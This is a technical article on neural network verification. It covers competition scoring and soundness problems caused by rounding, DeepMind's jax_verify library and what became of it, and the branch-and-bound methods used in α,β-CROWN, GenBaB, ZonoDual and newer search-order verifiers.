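Because every benchmark has the same weight, a tool that supports all of them has a large advantage. In their review of the first three years, the organisers consider this bias a useful incentive to build general tools, but worry that the work might discourage new teams. In 2022, 18 tools were registered but only 11 were submitted.

Ranking verifiers by the number of instances solved would create a different bias, because nearly a third of the instances in the 2026 regular track came from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units. Bright solved more instances than NNV that year but finished two places below it, because NNV supported more benchmarks.

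Entrants also help choose the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. For at least two of them, it removed the instances that ordinary CROWN could already prove, leaving problems that need the kind of techniques the team develops. The voting rule gives some protection against bias, since half of the entrants had to vote for each benchmark. Other choices worked against α,β-CROWN. Kaulen selected the 60 instances of a benchmark on certified training by how long α,β-CROWN took on them, and included 18 that it had failed to solve within 1,000 seconds.

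Oxford's problems were still in use in 2026, five years after OVAL's last ranked entry. The Relusplitter benchmark took some of its starting instances from oval21. It rewrites a network to make more of its ReLUs unstable without changing its outputs, which makes the property harder to prove.

The overall winner may not be the best verifier for every problem. In 2021, nnenum placed eighth overall but first on the small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, using only CPUs. It solved 185 instances there, the same number as α,β-CROWN, OVAL and VeriNet, but was usually faster. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, reports a similar pattern in the 2022 results. On fully connected networks, nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, each solved many instances that the other could not.

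Many of the organisers also compete. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report entered tools that year, though none was on the α,β-CROWN team. The organisers publish the benchmarks, results and scoring scripts, and in 2026 they also released the evaluation platform, so outsiders can check the scores.

#### Rounding errors and wrong proofs

The theorems behind these verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Most GPU tools can use 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. If a verifier computes a lower bound of 0.0000001 after millions of rounded operations, the true bound could be negative and the proof invalid.

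A tool can guard against rounding errors by always rounding in the safe direction. In 2021, ERAN did this everywhere except in its linear programming solver. Bak and colleagues note that such arithmetic can be up to 64 times slower than ordinary 32-bit calculation. The 2021 speed bonus therefore favoured tools that skipped this protection. α,β-CROWN and OVAL could use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, but without the protection. Brix and colleagues say in their review that few or none of the submitted tools were sound once rounding was taken into account.

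Wrong proofs are hard to detect because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. If every tool wrongly claims that a property is true, they all get 10 points. Since 2022, a tool that reports a counterexample has had to supply it, so one valid counterexample can expose a false proof, but only if some tool finds one.

Rounding also affected the checks on counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted an input slightly outside the permitted region, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for "refuting" it. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the original limits exactly. If the network's output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not penalise a tool that had proved the property on the basis of that counterexample. They concede that the result in extremely close cases can still depend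 on how a particular program runs the network.

Two of the 2026 benchmarks test for wrong proofs more directly. SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains counterexamples designed to be hard for standard attacks to find. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles into networks, using components inspired by the Reluplex hardness proof. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and the benchmark's designer knows which ones. The organisers plan to explore using such known answers in the scoring, and in the longer term they aim to require tools to produce proofs that can be checked independently.

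## What was jax_verify, and what became of it and its authors?

DeepMind gathered its verification methods into jax_verify, an open-source library for networks written in JAX, Google's system for numerical computing in Python. DeepMind created the repository in October 2020. Analytics India Magazine reported that DeepMind introduced the library along with two new verification algorithms. These were presumably SDP-FO and a "non-convex" dual method, since both papers also date from October 2020.

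### One call for most methods

Most functions in jax_verify's *API Reference* take the same two inputs, a JAX function and the bounds on its inputs, and return bounds on its outputs. The two-layer example from the discussion of β-CROWN takes only a few lines:

```python
def F(x):
    f = 0.6 + jax.nn.relu(x) - jax.nn.relu(x + 0.5)
    return 0.9 - jax.nn.relu(f)

region = jax_verify.IntervalBound(jnp.array([-1.0]), jnp.array([1.0]))
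out = jax_verify.interval_bound_propagation(F, region)
```

The library first traces the function. JAX runs F on a placeholder input and records each elementary operation, known as a primitive. jax_verify then simplifies this record by identifying activation functions such as ReLU and merging neighbouring linear operations. Finally, it goes through the record and applies a bounding rule to each step. With interval arithmetic, the steps are:

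| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| x | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 |
| x + 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| ReLU(x + 0.5) | 0 | 1.5 |
| f | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| ReLU(f) | 0 | 1.6 |
| F | −0.7 | 0.9 |

The call returns the last row as `out.lower` and `out.upper`. The true minimum of F is 0.3, but interval arithmetic fails to prove that F is positive.

To try another method, the user changes the function's name. The triangle linear program is an exception, because its function also needs the objective's coefficients and a method for computing the intermediate bounds. The documentation suggests interval arithmetic for that. Working through each method's rules by hand gives these results:

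| Function | Bounds on the last ReLU's input | Lower bound on F |
|---|---|---|
| `interval_bound_propagation` | −0.9 to 1.6 | −0.7 |
| `crownibp_bound_propagation` | −0.9 to 1.6 | −0.38 |
| `solve_planet_relaxation`, with interval arithmetic | −0.9 to 1.6 | −0.22 |
| `crown_bound_propagation` | −0.4 to 1.1 | −0.2 |
| `fastlin_bound_propagation` | −0.4 to 0.975 | −0.075 |

CROWN-IBP computes the intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic and uses CROWN's backward pass only for the output. The linear program solves its relaxation exactly but gives a looser bound than CROWN because it starts from looser intermediate bounds. Fast-Lin gives a tighter bound than CROWN because its slopes happen to suit this network.

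None of these calls proves the property, but optimising the slopes does, as the β-CROWN example showed. The later source code includes a routine that optimises the slopes for all the intermediate bounds together.

### Rules for each operation

This design separates the network from the verification method. The user doesn't have to describe the network as a list of layers, and a skip connection is just another addition in the record. To add a method, a developer writes rules for the primitives. If the chosen linear method has no rule for an operation in the network, the library stops with an error.

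For a linear step, the interval rule is the one described earlier. Products of two varying quantities are harder, and they occur in the attention layers of Transformers. For x between l and u and y between m and n, the library uses two lower bounds known as McCormick inequalities:

- xy ≥ mx + ly − lm
- xy ≥ nx + uy − un

It minimises each right-hand side over the intervals and keeps the higher result. This bound can be quite loose. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, each inequality gives −3, although the product can't fall below −1. A note in the code proposes using the four corner products instead, which would give −1. Matrix products already have a tighter rule.

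CROWN's backward pass needs a separate calculation for every hidden unit whose bounds it computes. The library runs these calculations in batches of limited size to control memory use. Each objective appears twice in its batch, once with its sign reversed. Because a lower bound on −z gives an upper bound on z, one pass produces both bounds.

jax_verify passes the constraints of the triangle linear program to CVXPY, a general optimisation package. This setup is slow, according to the API reference. The library defines the constraints one at a time to avoid turning each convolutional layer into a large matrix, and CVXPY is slow at defining many constraints.

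### The methods and their papers

Ecosyste.ms' *jax_verify*, an entry in a directory of open-source software, reproduces the repository's list of methods:

- Interval arithmetic, from Gowal and colleagues and from Mirman and colleagues (2018).
- Backward linear bounds, including Wong and Kolter's method, Fast-Lin (Weng and colleagues, 2018) and CROWN (Zhang and colleagues, 2018).
- Forward linear bounds (Xu and colleagues, 2020), which carry linear functions of the input through the network from the first layer to the last.
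- CROWN-IBP (Zhang and colleagues, 2019).
- The triangle linear program, from Ehlers.
- Mixed-integer programming, from Cheng and colleagues (2017) and Tjeng and colleagues (2019).
- The non-convex dual method (Bunel and colleagues, 2020).
- SDP-FO, from Dathathri and colleagues.
- The functional Lagrangian (Berrada and colleagues, 2021).

The last three came from DeepMind's own research. The non-convex method represents each hidden value as a number from 0 to 1 that gives its position between the lower and upper edges of its relaxation. This makes the problem non-convex, but the only constraint left on the hidden values is that these numbers stay between 0 and 1, which is easy to enforce. The solver then converts the point it reaches into a dual bound.

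The functional Lagrangian replaces each multiplier with a function of the network's variables. DeepMind's code allows linear and quadratic functions and small neural networks, among others. A linear function gives an ordinary Lagrangian relaxation.

DeepMind's experiment scripts use the functional Lagrangian to verify properties involving probabilities. In one set of tests, a classifier trained on handwritten digits receives images of characters from a different dataset, and the verifier bounds how confident the classifier can become when those images change slightly. Some of the networks have random weights. The scripts use fast approximate solvers to find good multipliers, then recompute the final result with a method that gives a valid bound. SDP-FO separates its search from its final certificate in the same way.

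The list includes newer DeepMind duals and the CROWN group's methods, but neither DeepMind's 2018 dual nor Lagrangian decomposition. The DeepMind and Oxford work began with those two solvers, and OVAL had both.

### A branch-and-bound search in the source code

The source code contains branch and bound, although the repository's list doesn't mention it. DeepMind writes a property as "the output is at most zero" and tries to prove an upper bound below zero. The search always splits the subproblem with the highest upper bound. If it hasn't settled the property after a fixed number of rounds, it returns the best bound so far.

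A second version evaluates many subproblems at once, as BaDNB does. It pads incomplete batches with copies of the original, unsplit problem so that every batch has the same size. Another routine, whose name refers to filtering, takes both a full bounding method and an approximate one. It resembles Oxford's FSB.

One of the bounding methods for this search is β-CROWN. DeepMind's code describes the function as computing bounds "in the style of Beta-Crown" and links to the paper by Wang and colleagues. It uses separate optimisers for the slopes and the split multipliers. It also allows a split at any value v, where the ReLU version of β-CROWN splits only at zero. For each split, the backward pass adds

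- −β(z − v) if the split constraint is z ≥ v
- +β(z − v) if it is z ≤ v

with β ≥ 0. Setting v = 0 gives the terms in the original method. A split away from zero could be useful for a sigmoid, which has no kink at which to split it.

The non-convex solver treats split constraints the same way, with a non-negative multiplier for each. The comments in that part of the code derive the term from ordinary Lagrangian duality and don't mention β-CROWN. This supports the earlier point that the β term is a natural step for anyone who adds branching to a dual method, though it doesn't show which group had the idea first.

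DeepMind and Oxford both adopted β-CROWN and credited Wang and colleagues. The CROWN group's influence on them is therefore easier to document than any influence of the earlier dual solvers on β-CROWN.

### From release to archive

DeepMind created the repository on 19 October 2020 and last changed the code on 18 August 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms. Google DeepMind's *jax_verify* repository page shows that the owner archived the repository on 21 October 2024, but gives no reason. The repository is now read-only, so anyone can still copy and use the code, but nobody can submit changes or report problems there.

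The page also shows 16 commits (recorded sets of changes), very few for a library with so many methods, so DeepMind probably developed the code internally and published it in large batches. One comment in the source describes an optimiser as a reimplementation of code at what looks like an internal file path.

PyPI, the standard index of Python packages, lists one release of jax_verify, version 1.0. The documentation for the stable version covers interval arithmetic, Fast-Lin, CROWN, CROWN-IBP and the triangle linear program. Its *Index* also lists the SDP-FO functions but has no entry for the functional Lagrangian or branch and bound. DeepMind told users who wanted the latest version to install it from the repository, and anyone who wanted to use branch and bound would have had to work from the source code.

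By July 2024, 139 GitHub users had starred the repository and 25 had forked it, which suggests some outside interest but doesn't show how many people used the library in research. DeepMind clearly used it for its own experiments, since the code includes scripts and settings for the functional Lagrangian tests and downloads the trained networks from DeepMind's storage. Those tests use the non-convex method to compute intermediate bounds, so the library also let DeepMind combine its methods.

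#### Comparison with auto_LiRPA

The CROWN group's library, auto_LiRPA, did a similar job for PyTorch. The user wraps a model in an object and, according to the library's documentation, chooses a bounding method by name, such as "IBP", "CROWN-IBP" or "CROWN". An optional matrix converts the classifier's scores into margins, which are differences between scores. With jax_verify, the user can write that subtraction directly into the function to be verified.

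Both libraries trace the network automatically and offer interval, forward and backward bounds. Both also came to include optimised slopes and β-CROWN. The list of algorithms in the auto_LiRPA documentation then goes further in the direction of competitive verification:

- GCP-CROWN, for cutting planes.
- GenBaB, for splitting non-linear functions other than ReLU.
- INVPROP, which uses constraints on the network's output to tighten bounds.

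jax_verify had a wider range of dual methods, including the semidefinite and functional ones.

The larger difference was what the developers built around each library. α,β-CROWN uses auto_LiRPA to compute its bounds, so improvements to the library can directly improve a verifier that the same developers still enter in competitions. DeepMind published jax_verify mainly as a collection of methods and research code. It had a branch-and-bound search, but the documentation didn't present a complete verifier for outsiders to use. This may help explain why auto_LiRPA stayed more prominent in verification, though the choice of PyTorch or JAX could also have mattered.

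### Did the team disperse?

The archived repository shows that DeepMind stopped developing this library in public, but not that the researchers left DeepMind or gave up verification. They could have continued their research without the library.

Their papers from 2018 to 2021 show researchers at DeepMind and Oxford working together, and at least one apparently moving between the two. Rudy Bunel co-wrote DeepMind's interval paper in 2018. The branch-and-bound paper by Bunel and colleagues, submitted in June 2019 and published in February 2020, lists him, Philip Torr and M. Pawan Kumar at Oxford and Pushmeet Kohli at DeepMind. By October 2020, Bunel had also co-written the SDP-FO paper. Oxford was not among the institutions behind it, so he had probably moved to DeepMind by then.

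The Oxford group continued to work on verification after that. *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification* (Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar, July 2021) extended the earlier work on learned branching. The three, who all gave Oxford addresses, trained one graph neural network to imitate strong branching and another to help compute tighter lower bounds. Jaeckle and Kumar were also on that year's OVAL competition team with De Palma.

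DeepMind kept working on jax_verify after February 2021, the date of the functional Lagrangian paper, which is the newest in the library's list of methods. The library also includes a version of β-CROWN, which DeepMind must have added later because the β-CROWN paper appeared in March 2021. The copyright notices in the code run to 2023, so DeepMind was still maintaining verification code two years after BaDNB, the last of the joint Oxford–DeepMind solvers described above.

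The original developers seem to have moved on from jax_verify, but the archive date is not evidence that the team broke up. The one apparent move documented in these papers is Bunel's, from one half of the collaboration to the other.

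## Which of the techniques are in use today?

Most of BaDNB's search procedure has a counterpart in today's α,β-CROWN, but the decomposition dual that BaDNB used to compute bounds does not. Two sets of documentation give α,β-CROWN's default settings. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* lists the options that users can set from the 2026 release of MATLAB, and auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* covers the library that computes the bounds. A technique missing from both could still be in the code, either without its own setting or under an option that MATLAB doesn't offer.

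| Technique | In α,β-CROWN | Also found in | Work credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual bounds raised by gradient steps and stopped early | Default | OVAL, MN-BaB, Bright | The CROWN group's own papers |
| Batches of subproblems on a GPU | Default | OVAL, jax_verify | The CROWN group's earlier work and a 2021 Oxford paper |
| Multipliers inherited from the parent | No documented option | BaDNB | None documented |
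| Most intermediate bounds fixed before branching | Default | BaDNB | The β-CROWN paper, which notes a similar observation from Oxford |
| Filtering branching candidates, then testing them | Default | OVAL, ModelVerification | The BaDNB paper |
| Decomposition dual and proximal solver | No documented option | OVAL | None documented |
| Learned branching | No documented option | Separate Oxford code | Lu and Kumar, as related work |

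Less detail is available for the other leading tools. PyRAT, NeuralSAT and Marabou share the outer branch-and-bound search with the Oxford work. PyRAT is best known for zonotopes, NeuralSAT for clause learning and Marabou for the Reluplex procedure, but these features did not originate in that work.

### Bounds that stop early

By default, α,β-CROWN takes 100 steps to improve the slopes before branching starts. During branch and bound, it takes up to 50 steps to improve the slopes and split multipliers, compared with 20 in the 2021 experiments. It can stop sooner if the bound has not improved for 10 steps. auto_LiRPA uses Adam for these steps, as Oxford's supergradient solver did. A program built on the library can also set it to stop once a bound passes a chosen threshold, which is how DeepMind proposed to use its "anytime" dual in 2018.

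The library keeps the best bound it has found, because a gradient step can overshoot. Suppose a split makes the first ReLU in the running example inactive. The β-CROWN bound is then −0.15 − |β − 0.75|. Steps of 0.6 from β = 0 give bounds of −0.9, −0.3 and −0.6. All three are valid, so a solver can return the best, −0.3. To save time, the library starts recording the best bound only halfway through the run.

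MathWorks cites three papers for these methods, all from the CROWN group. It has little reason to trace a method's origins in user documentation, so these citations are only weak evidence about DeepMind's influence.

### Batches, inherited multipliers and fixed bounds

The default batch contains 64 subproblems, but a GPU can process tens of thousands at once when the verifier splits the input region into smaller boxes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes input splitting for networks that control machines. A typical task is to prove that a control system settles at its target by showing that a measure of its distance from the target falls at every step. The verifier first searches for an input that violates the property, then tries bound propagation alone, and finally splits the input region.

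To choose which input to split, the verifier uses the linear lower bound it has just computed. It multiplies the absolute value of each input's coefficient by the width of that input's range and splits the input with the largest product. Suppose the bound is 3x₁ − x₂ and the ranges have widths 1 and 2. The products are 3 and 2, so the verifier splits x₁, while a rule that always halves the longest side would split x₂. The newer rule needs much less computation per decision than Oxford's BaBSB, which tried splitting each input and computed bounds for both halves before choosing.

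BaDNB also started each child from its parent's multipliers. α,β-CROWN may do the same, but neither set of documentation mentions it. The Intelligent Control Lab's ModelVerification toolbox has a function for β splits that takes an argument called "inheritance". The name suggests something similar, but the documentation doesn't explain what the child inherits.

α,β-CROWN shares BaDNB's practice of computing most intermediate bounds before the search. By default, auto_LiRPA optimises only the final layer's bounds and leaves the others fixed. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2025) say that during branching their version of the verifier updates the bounds only for the units it splits. They credit this choice to Wang and colleagues.

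Other verifiers still update more of the bounds. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a loop that tightens the bounds on a network's units after each split, to slow the growth of the search tree. The α,β-CROWN developers have also begun to reconsider keeping bounds fixed. Their *Clip and Verify*, presented in 2025, introduces two GPU methods that shrink the input region and tighten bounds at any layer. In the running example, shrinking the region after a split on the first ReLU would tighten the second unit's bounds, which the verifier needs to prove the property from that split.

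### Choosing the split

α,β-CROWN still chooses ReLU splits in the way that De Palma and colleagues introduced with FSB. Its default rule, called "kfsb", uses a quick score to select candidates and then computes bounds to compare them. The MATLAB default is three candidates. The rule ranks each split by its worse child, as FSB did, although users can switch to the better child, which MathWorks says can work better on some models.

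The verifier also offers the original "fsb", which is slower and more accurate, and BaBSR's rule, which is faster and less accurate. Shi and colleagues call FSB the verifier's default for ReLUs and credit it to De Palma and colleagues. ModelVerification also has a function that computes "kfsb" scores, so the variant is no longer limited to the CROWN group's own software.

The MATLAB options contain no learned branching rules, only hand-written ones. Shi and colleagues cite Lu and Kumar's graph network as related work and say that it may inspire later rules for other activations. Learned branching is probably absent partly because FSB had already outperformed the graph network in Oxford's tests and needed no training data.

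The options also omit Oxford's decomposition dual and its proximal solver. The listed bounding methods are interval arithmetic, CROWN, α-CROWN, and forward and mixed propagation. α,β-CROWN would gain little from adding the decomposition dual, since β-CROWN can reach the same best bound when the intermediate bounds are fixed and can also optimise those bounds when they are not.

### Branching beyond ReLU

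DeepMind's 2018 dual method could bound networks with sigmoid and tanh activations, but BaDNB and β-CROWN could branch only on ReLUs. Shi and colleagues removed this limit in α,β-CROWN with GenBaB, which can branch on sigmoid and tanh as well as on the multiplications and divisions in more complicated networks.

Sigmoid and sine curves have no kink to mark where to split them. Like the version of β-CROWN in jax_verify, GenBaB can split a unit's input range [l, u] at any point p inside it, giving one subproblem the range [l, p] and the other [p, u]. As with ReLU splits, it uses Lagrange multipliers to add the new limits to the bound, a method Shi and colleagues credit to Wang and colleagues.

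GenBaB chooses p to make the children's relaxations tight. Each child's relaxation bounds the function with an upper line and a lower line, and GenBaB looks for the p that minimizes the area between the lines on [l, p] plus the area between the lines on [p, u].

The second unit in the running example, a ReLU with an input between −0.5 and 1.5, illustrates the measure. Splitting in the middle, at 0.5, leaves one child with the range [−0.5, 0.5], which still contains the kink at zero. On that range, the upper line is 0.5x + 0.25 and the lower line is sx for some slope s, so the area between them is 0.25 for every s. Splitting at zero instead makes the ReLU linear on both children, so the total area is zero.

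For a sine function on [−2, 3], the midpoint is 0.5, but GenBaB's best branching point is 1.52, close to the peak of the curve. Finding such points during verification would take too long, so GenBaB computes them in advance for many pairs of lower and upper bounds and stores them in a table. During the search, it looks up the closest pair. Building the table took 49 to 112 seconds for the simpler networks and about 12 minutes for the more complicated ones, and a user needs to build it only once for each network.

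#### Estimating the effect of a split

GenBaB chooses which unit to split using a rule called Bound Propagation with Shortcuts (BBPS), which estimates the bound for each child subproblem without a full backward pass. While computing the initial bounds, the verifier saves linear upper and lower bounds on each hidden unit in terms of the network's input. It can then use these saved bounds to go directly from the hidden unit to the input.

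Suppose that after a possible split, the bound at a hidden unit z is 2z − 1, and the saved lower bound on z is 0.5x + 0.2. Substituting the saved bound for z gives x − 0.6. If x lies between −1 and 1, the estimate for that child is −1.6. BaBSR's rule stops before reaching the input and ignores the remaining linear terms.

Shi and colleagues tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-10 classifiers with several activation functions. They removed images that CROWN could verify and those on which an attack succeeded, then kept up to 100 of the rest. The time limit was 300 seconds per image. In the table, "4×100" means four layers of 100 units, and GELU is a smooth alternative to ReLU.

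| Network | No branching | BaBSR-style rule, split in the middle | BBPS, split in the middle | BBPS with optimised points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GELU 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

Most of the improvement over the BaBSR-style rule comes from the BBPS branching heuristic. Optimising the branching points added few verified images for the sigmoid and tanh networks, but eight for the smaller GELU network. On the larger GELU network, the full method did no better than the simplest form of branching.

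GenBaB also improved results on six of eight MNIST networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, usually by smaller amounts. Shi and colleagues say the initial bounds for the other two were typically too loose for branching to help.

#### Results that depend on ReLUs

The largest gains came on Vision Transformers, image classifiers that combine ReLUs with many other operations. On one of them, α,β-CROWN verified 3 images without branching, 70 when it branched only on the ReLUs with FSB, and 72 with GenBaB. Across the four Transformers tested, GenBaB verified only one or two more images than FSB, so most of the benefit came from branching itself, which FSB, the Oxford rule, already provided.

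The new rule mattered more on a benchmark about electricity supply. The network takes power demands as input and plans the output of power plants, and the verifier checks that the plan respects physical constraints. One of the 23 properties was false. α,β-CROWN proved 16 of the other 22 without branching, 18 with FSB on the ReLUs, and 21 with BBPS on the ReLUs, while GenBaB proved all 22.

For this benchmark, Zhouxing Shi's *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml* also turns on a filter for splits of general functions and allows 200 candidates. MathWorks describes this filter as similar to "kfsb" and leaves it off by default. So GenBaB has its own scoring rule but can still test a shortlist, as FSB does.

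### Zonotopes inside the decomposition

Researchers outside Oxford and DeepMind have built directly on the decomposition dual. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) starts from Bunel and colleagues' formulation, which has two copies of each hidden input and multipliers ρ that make the copies agree. Its method, ZonoDual, changes the set of values that a layer's hidden inputs can take.

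Oxford's solver gives each hidden input its own interval. The intervals form a box, which cannot represent relationships between the units. ZonoDual replaces the box with a zonotope, the set of points c + Ey, where c is a fixed centre, E is a matrix and every entry of y lies between −1 and 1. Several units can depend on the same entry of y, so a zonotope can represent units that rise and fall together.

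In the running example, z₁ = x and z₂ = x + 0.5. The zonotope is therefore the line segment (0, 0.5) + y(1, 1), with y between −1 and 1. The solver has to minimise 0.6 + ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) along this segment. It is enough to check the two ends and the points where the segment crosses an axis:

| Point (z₁, z₂) | Value |
|---|---|
| (−1, −0.5) | 0.6 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 0.6 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.1 |
| (1, 1.5) | 0.1 |

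The bound is 0.1, the exact minimum, even with every multiplier at zero. With a box, the bound was −0.9 with zero multipliers and −0.15 with the best ones. For any fixed ρ, replacing the box with a smaller set inside it cannot lower the bound and may raise it, so ZonoDual can give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation without branching.

The inner minimisation is much harder over large zonotopes. Oxford's solver could treat each unit separately and compare at most three points. Jordan and colleagues proved that the same problem over a general zonotope is as hard as verifying a two-layer network, so they divide the units into pairs. Each pair gives a two-dimensional zonotope, and the minimum over it lies at a corner, at a point where its boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin. Their solver finds these points once, then runs 1,000 steps of Adam on a GPU to improve ρ.

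After the ascent, ZonoDual can merge pairs in the last layer into groups of 20 units and use a mixed-integer solver to compute a tighter final bound. In a longer run on one MNIST network, enlarging the groups improved the bound much faster than continuing the ascent. The first 1,000 steps, with pairs, gave a bound of −16.52 after 6 seconds, and merging the pairs raised it to −11.73 in another 1.4 seconds. Another 50 steps of ascent with the mixed-integer solver took over 150 seconds and raised the bound by only 0.78. A final evaluation with still larger groups then raised it to −5.63 in 8 seconds.

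#### How the first-order solvers compared

ZonoDual and Oxford's solvers are first-order methods: they use gradients or linear approximations, and each step needs little computation. Jordan and colleagues' experiments therefore also provide an outside test of Oxford's proximal solver. On an MNIST network with 5,196 hidden units, they bounded every hidden unit in turn to get tight intermediate bounds. The average times per image were:

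| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Oxford's proximal solver | 15 s |
| Oxford's solver, followed by ZonoDual | 52 s |
| Active Set, 256 iterations | 139 s |
| Active Set, 512 iterations | 289 s |
| Triangle linear program | 2,132 s |

The proximal solver was almost 140 times as fast as the linear program, and its bounds were only slightly looser. ZonoDual's final bounds were comparable to or tighter than those from 512 iterations of Active Set. The speed ranking changed in the test that bounded only the network's output. Oxford's solver took 2.5 seconds, the linear program 4.8 and the version of ZonoDual with pairs 10.9.

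In another test, ZonoDual and Oxford's proximal solver both ran without branching, and ZonoDual verified more images on all five MNIST networks. β-CROWN, which used branching, verified far more. On a small convolutional network, the proximal solver verified 16.6% of images in an average of 6 seconds, ZonoDual verified 52.6% in 38 seconds, and β-CROWN verified 72.7% in 7 seconds. The β-CROWN times are not directly comparable with the others because they come from Wang and colleagues' paper.

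Jordan and colleagues say that their method, ZonoDual, could also run inside branch and bound. But they doubt that it would overtake β-CROWN, which computes each bound so quickly that it can process millions of subproblems. ZonoDual's bounds are tighter than those of the dual it extends, but, as with Active Set, the tighter bounds take longer to compute.

### Which subproblem comes first?

Some recent work changes only the order in which a verifier explores subproblems. In *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present ABONN, which tries to reach a counterexample sooner. It gives each unsolved subproblem the score

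λ × depth / K + (1 − λ) × p / p_min,

where depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLUs, p is the subproblem's negative lower bound and p_min is the lowest such bound. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. A very negative bound suggests that the network may violate the property there. Depth matters because relaxations get tighter as splits accumulate, so a negative bound deep in the tree is more likely to reflect a real counterexample.

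For a network with 100 ReLUs, λ = 0.5 and a lowest bound of −2, a subproblem with a bound of −1 after ten splits scores 0.30. Another with a bound of −1.5 after two splits scores 0.385, so it looks more promising. ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which adds a bonus for less-explored branches, so it doesn't always follow the highest score.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea further in a verifier called Oliva. One version always takes the most promising subproblem. The other uses simulated annealing, which accepts less promising subproblems fairly often at the start and less often as the search continues. Because those choices are random, a user can rerun the search with different seeds if it misses a counterexample.

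| Verifier | Problems tested | Largest speed-up on MNIST | Largest speed-up on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABONN | 552 | 15.2 times | 24.7 times |
| Oliva | 690 | 25 times | 80 times |

These are the best cases, so typical gains may be much smaller. BaDNB already took the subproblems with the lowest bounds first, and jax_verify used the equivalent rule, so both teams' description of existing branch and bound as "first come, first served" doesn't fit all the earlier verifiers. Oliva's greedy version differs from BaDNB and jax_verify mainly by also considering depth.

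Zhang, Bandara and colleagues found that Oliva was particularly efficient on false properties. A verifier has to prove every subproblem in the tree when a property is true, so the order in which it visits them doesn't change their number if the bounds and branching rule stay the same. When the property is false, it can stop at the first counterexample, and a good order may let it skip most of the tree.

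The benefit of a better search order also depends on how many false properties reach branch and bound. By default, α,β-CROWN first runs an attack with 100 steps from each of 64 random starting points. SuperSimple's results in the 2026 competition suggest that an ordinary attack disproves most false properties, so a better search order can help mainly with the rest.
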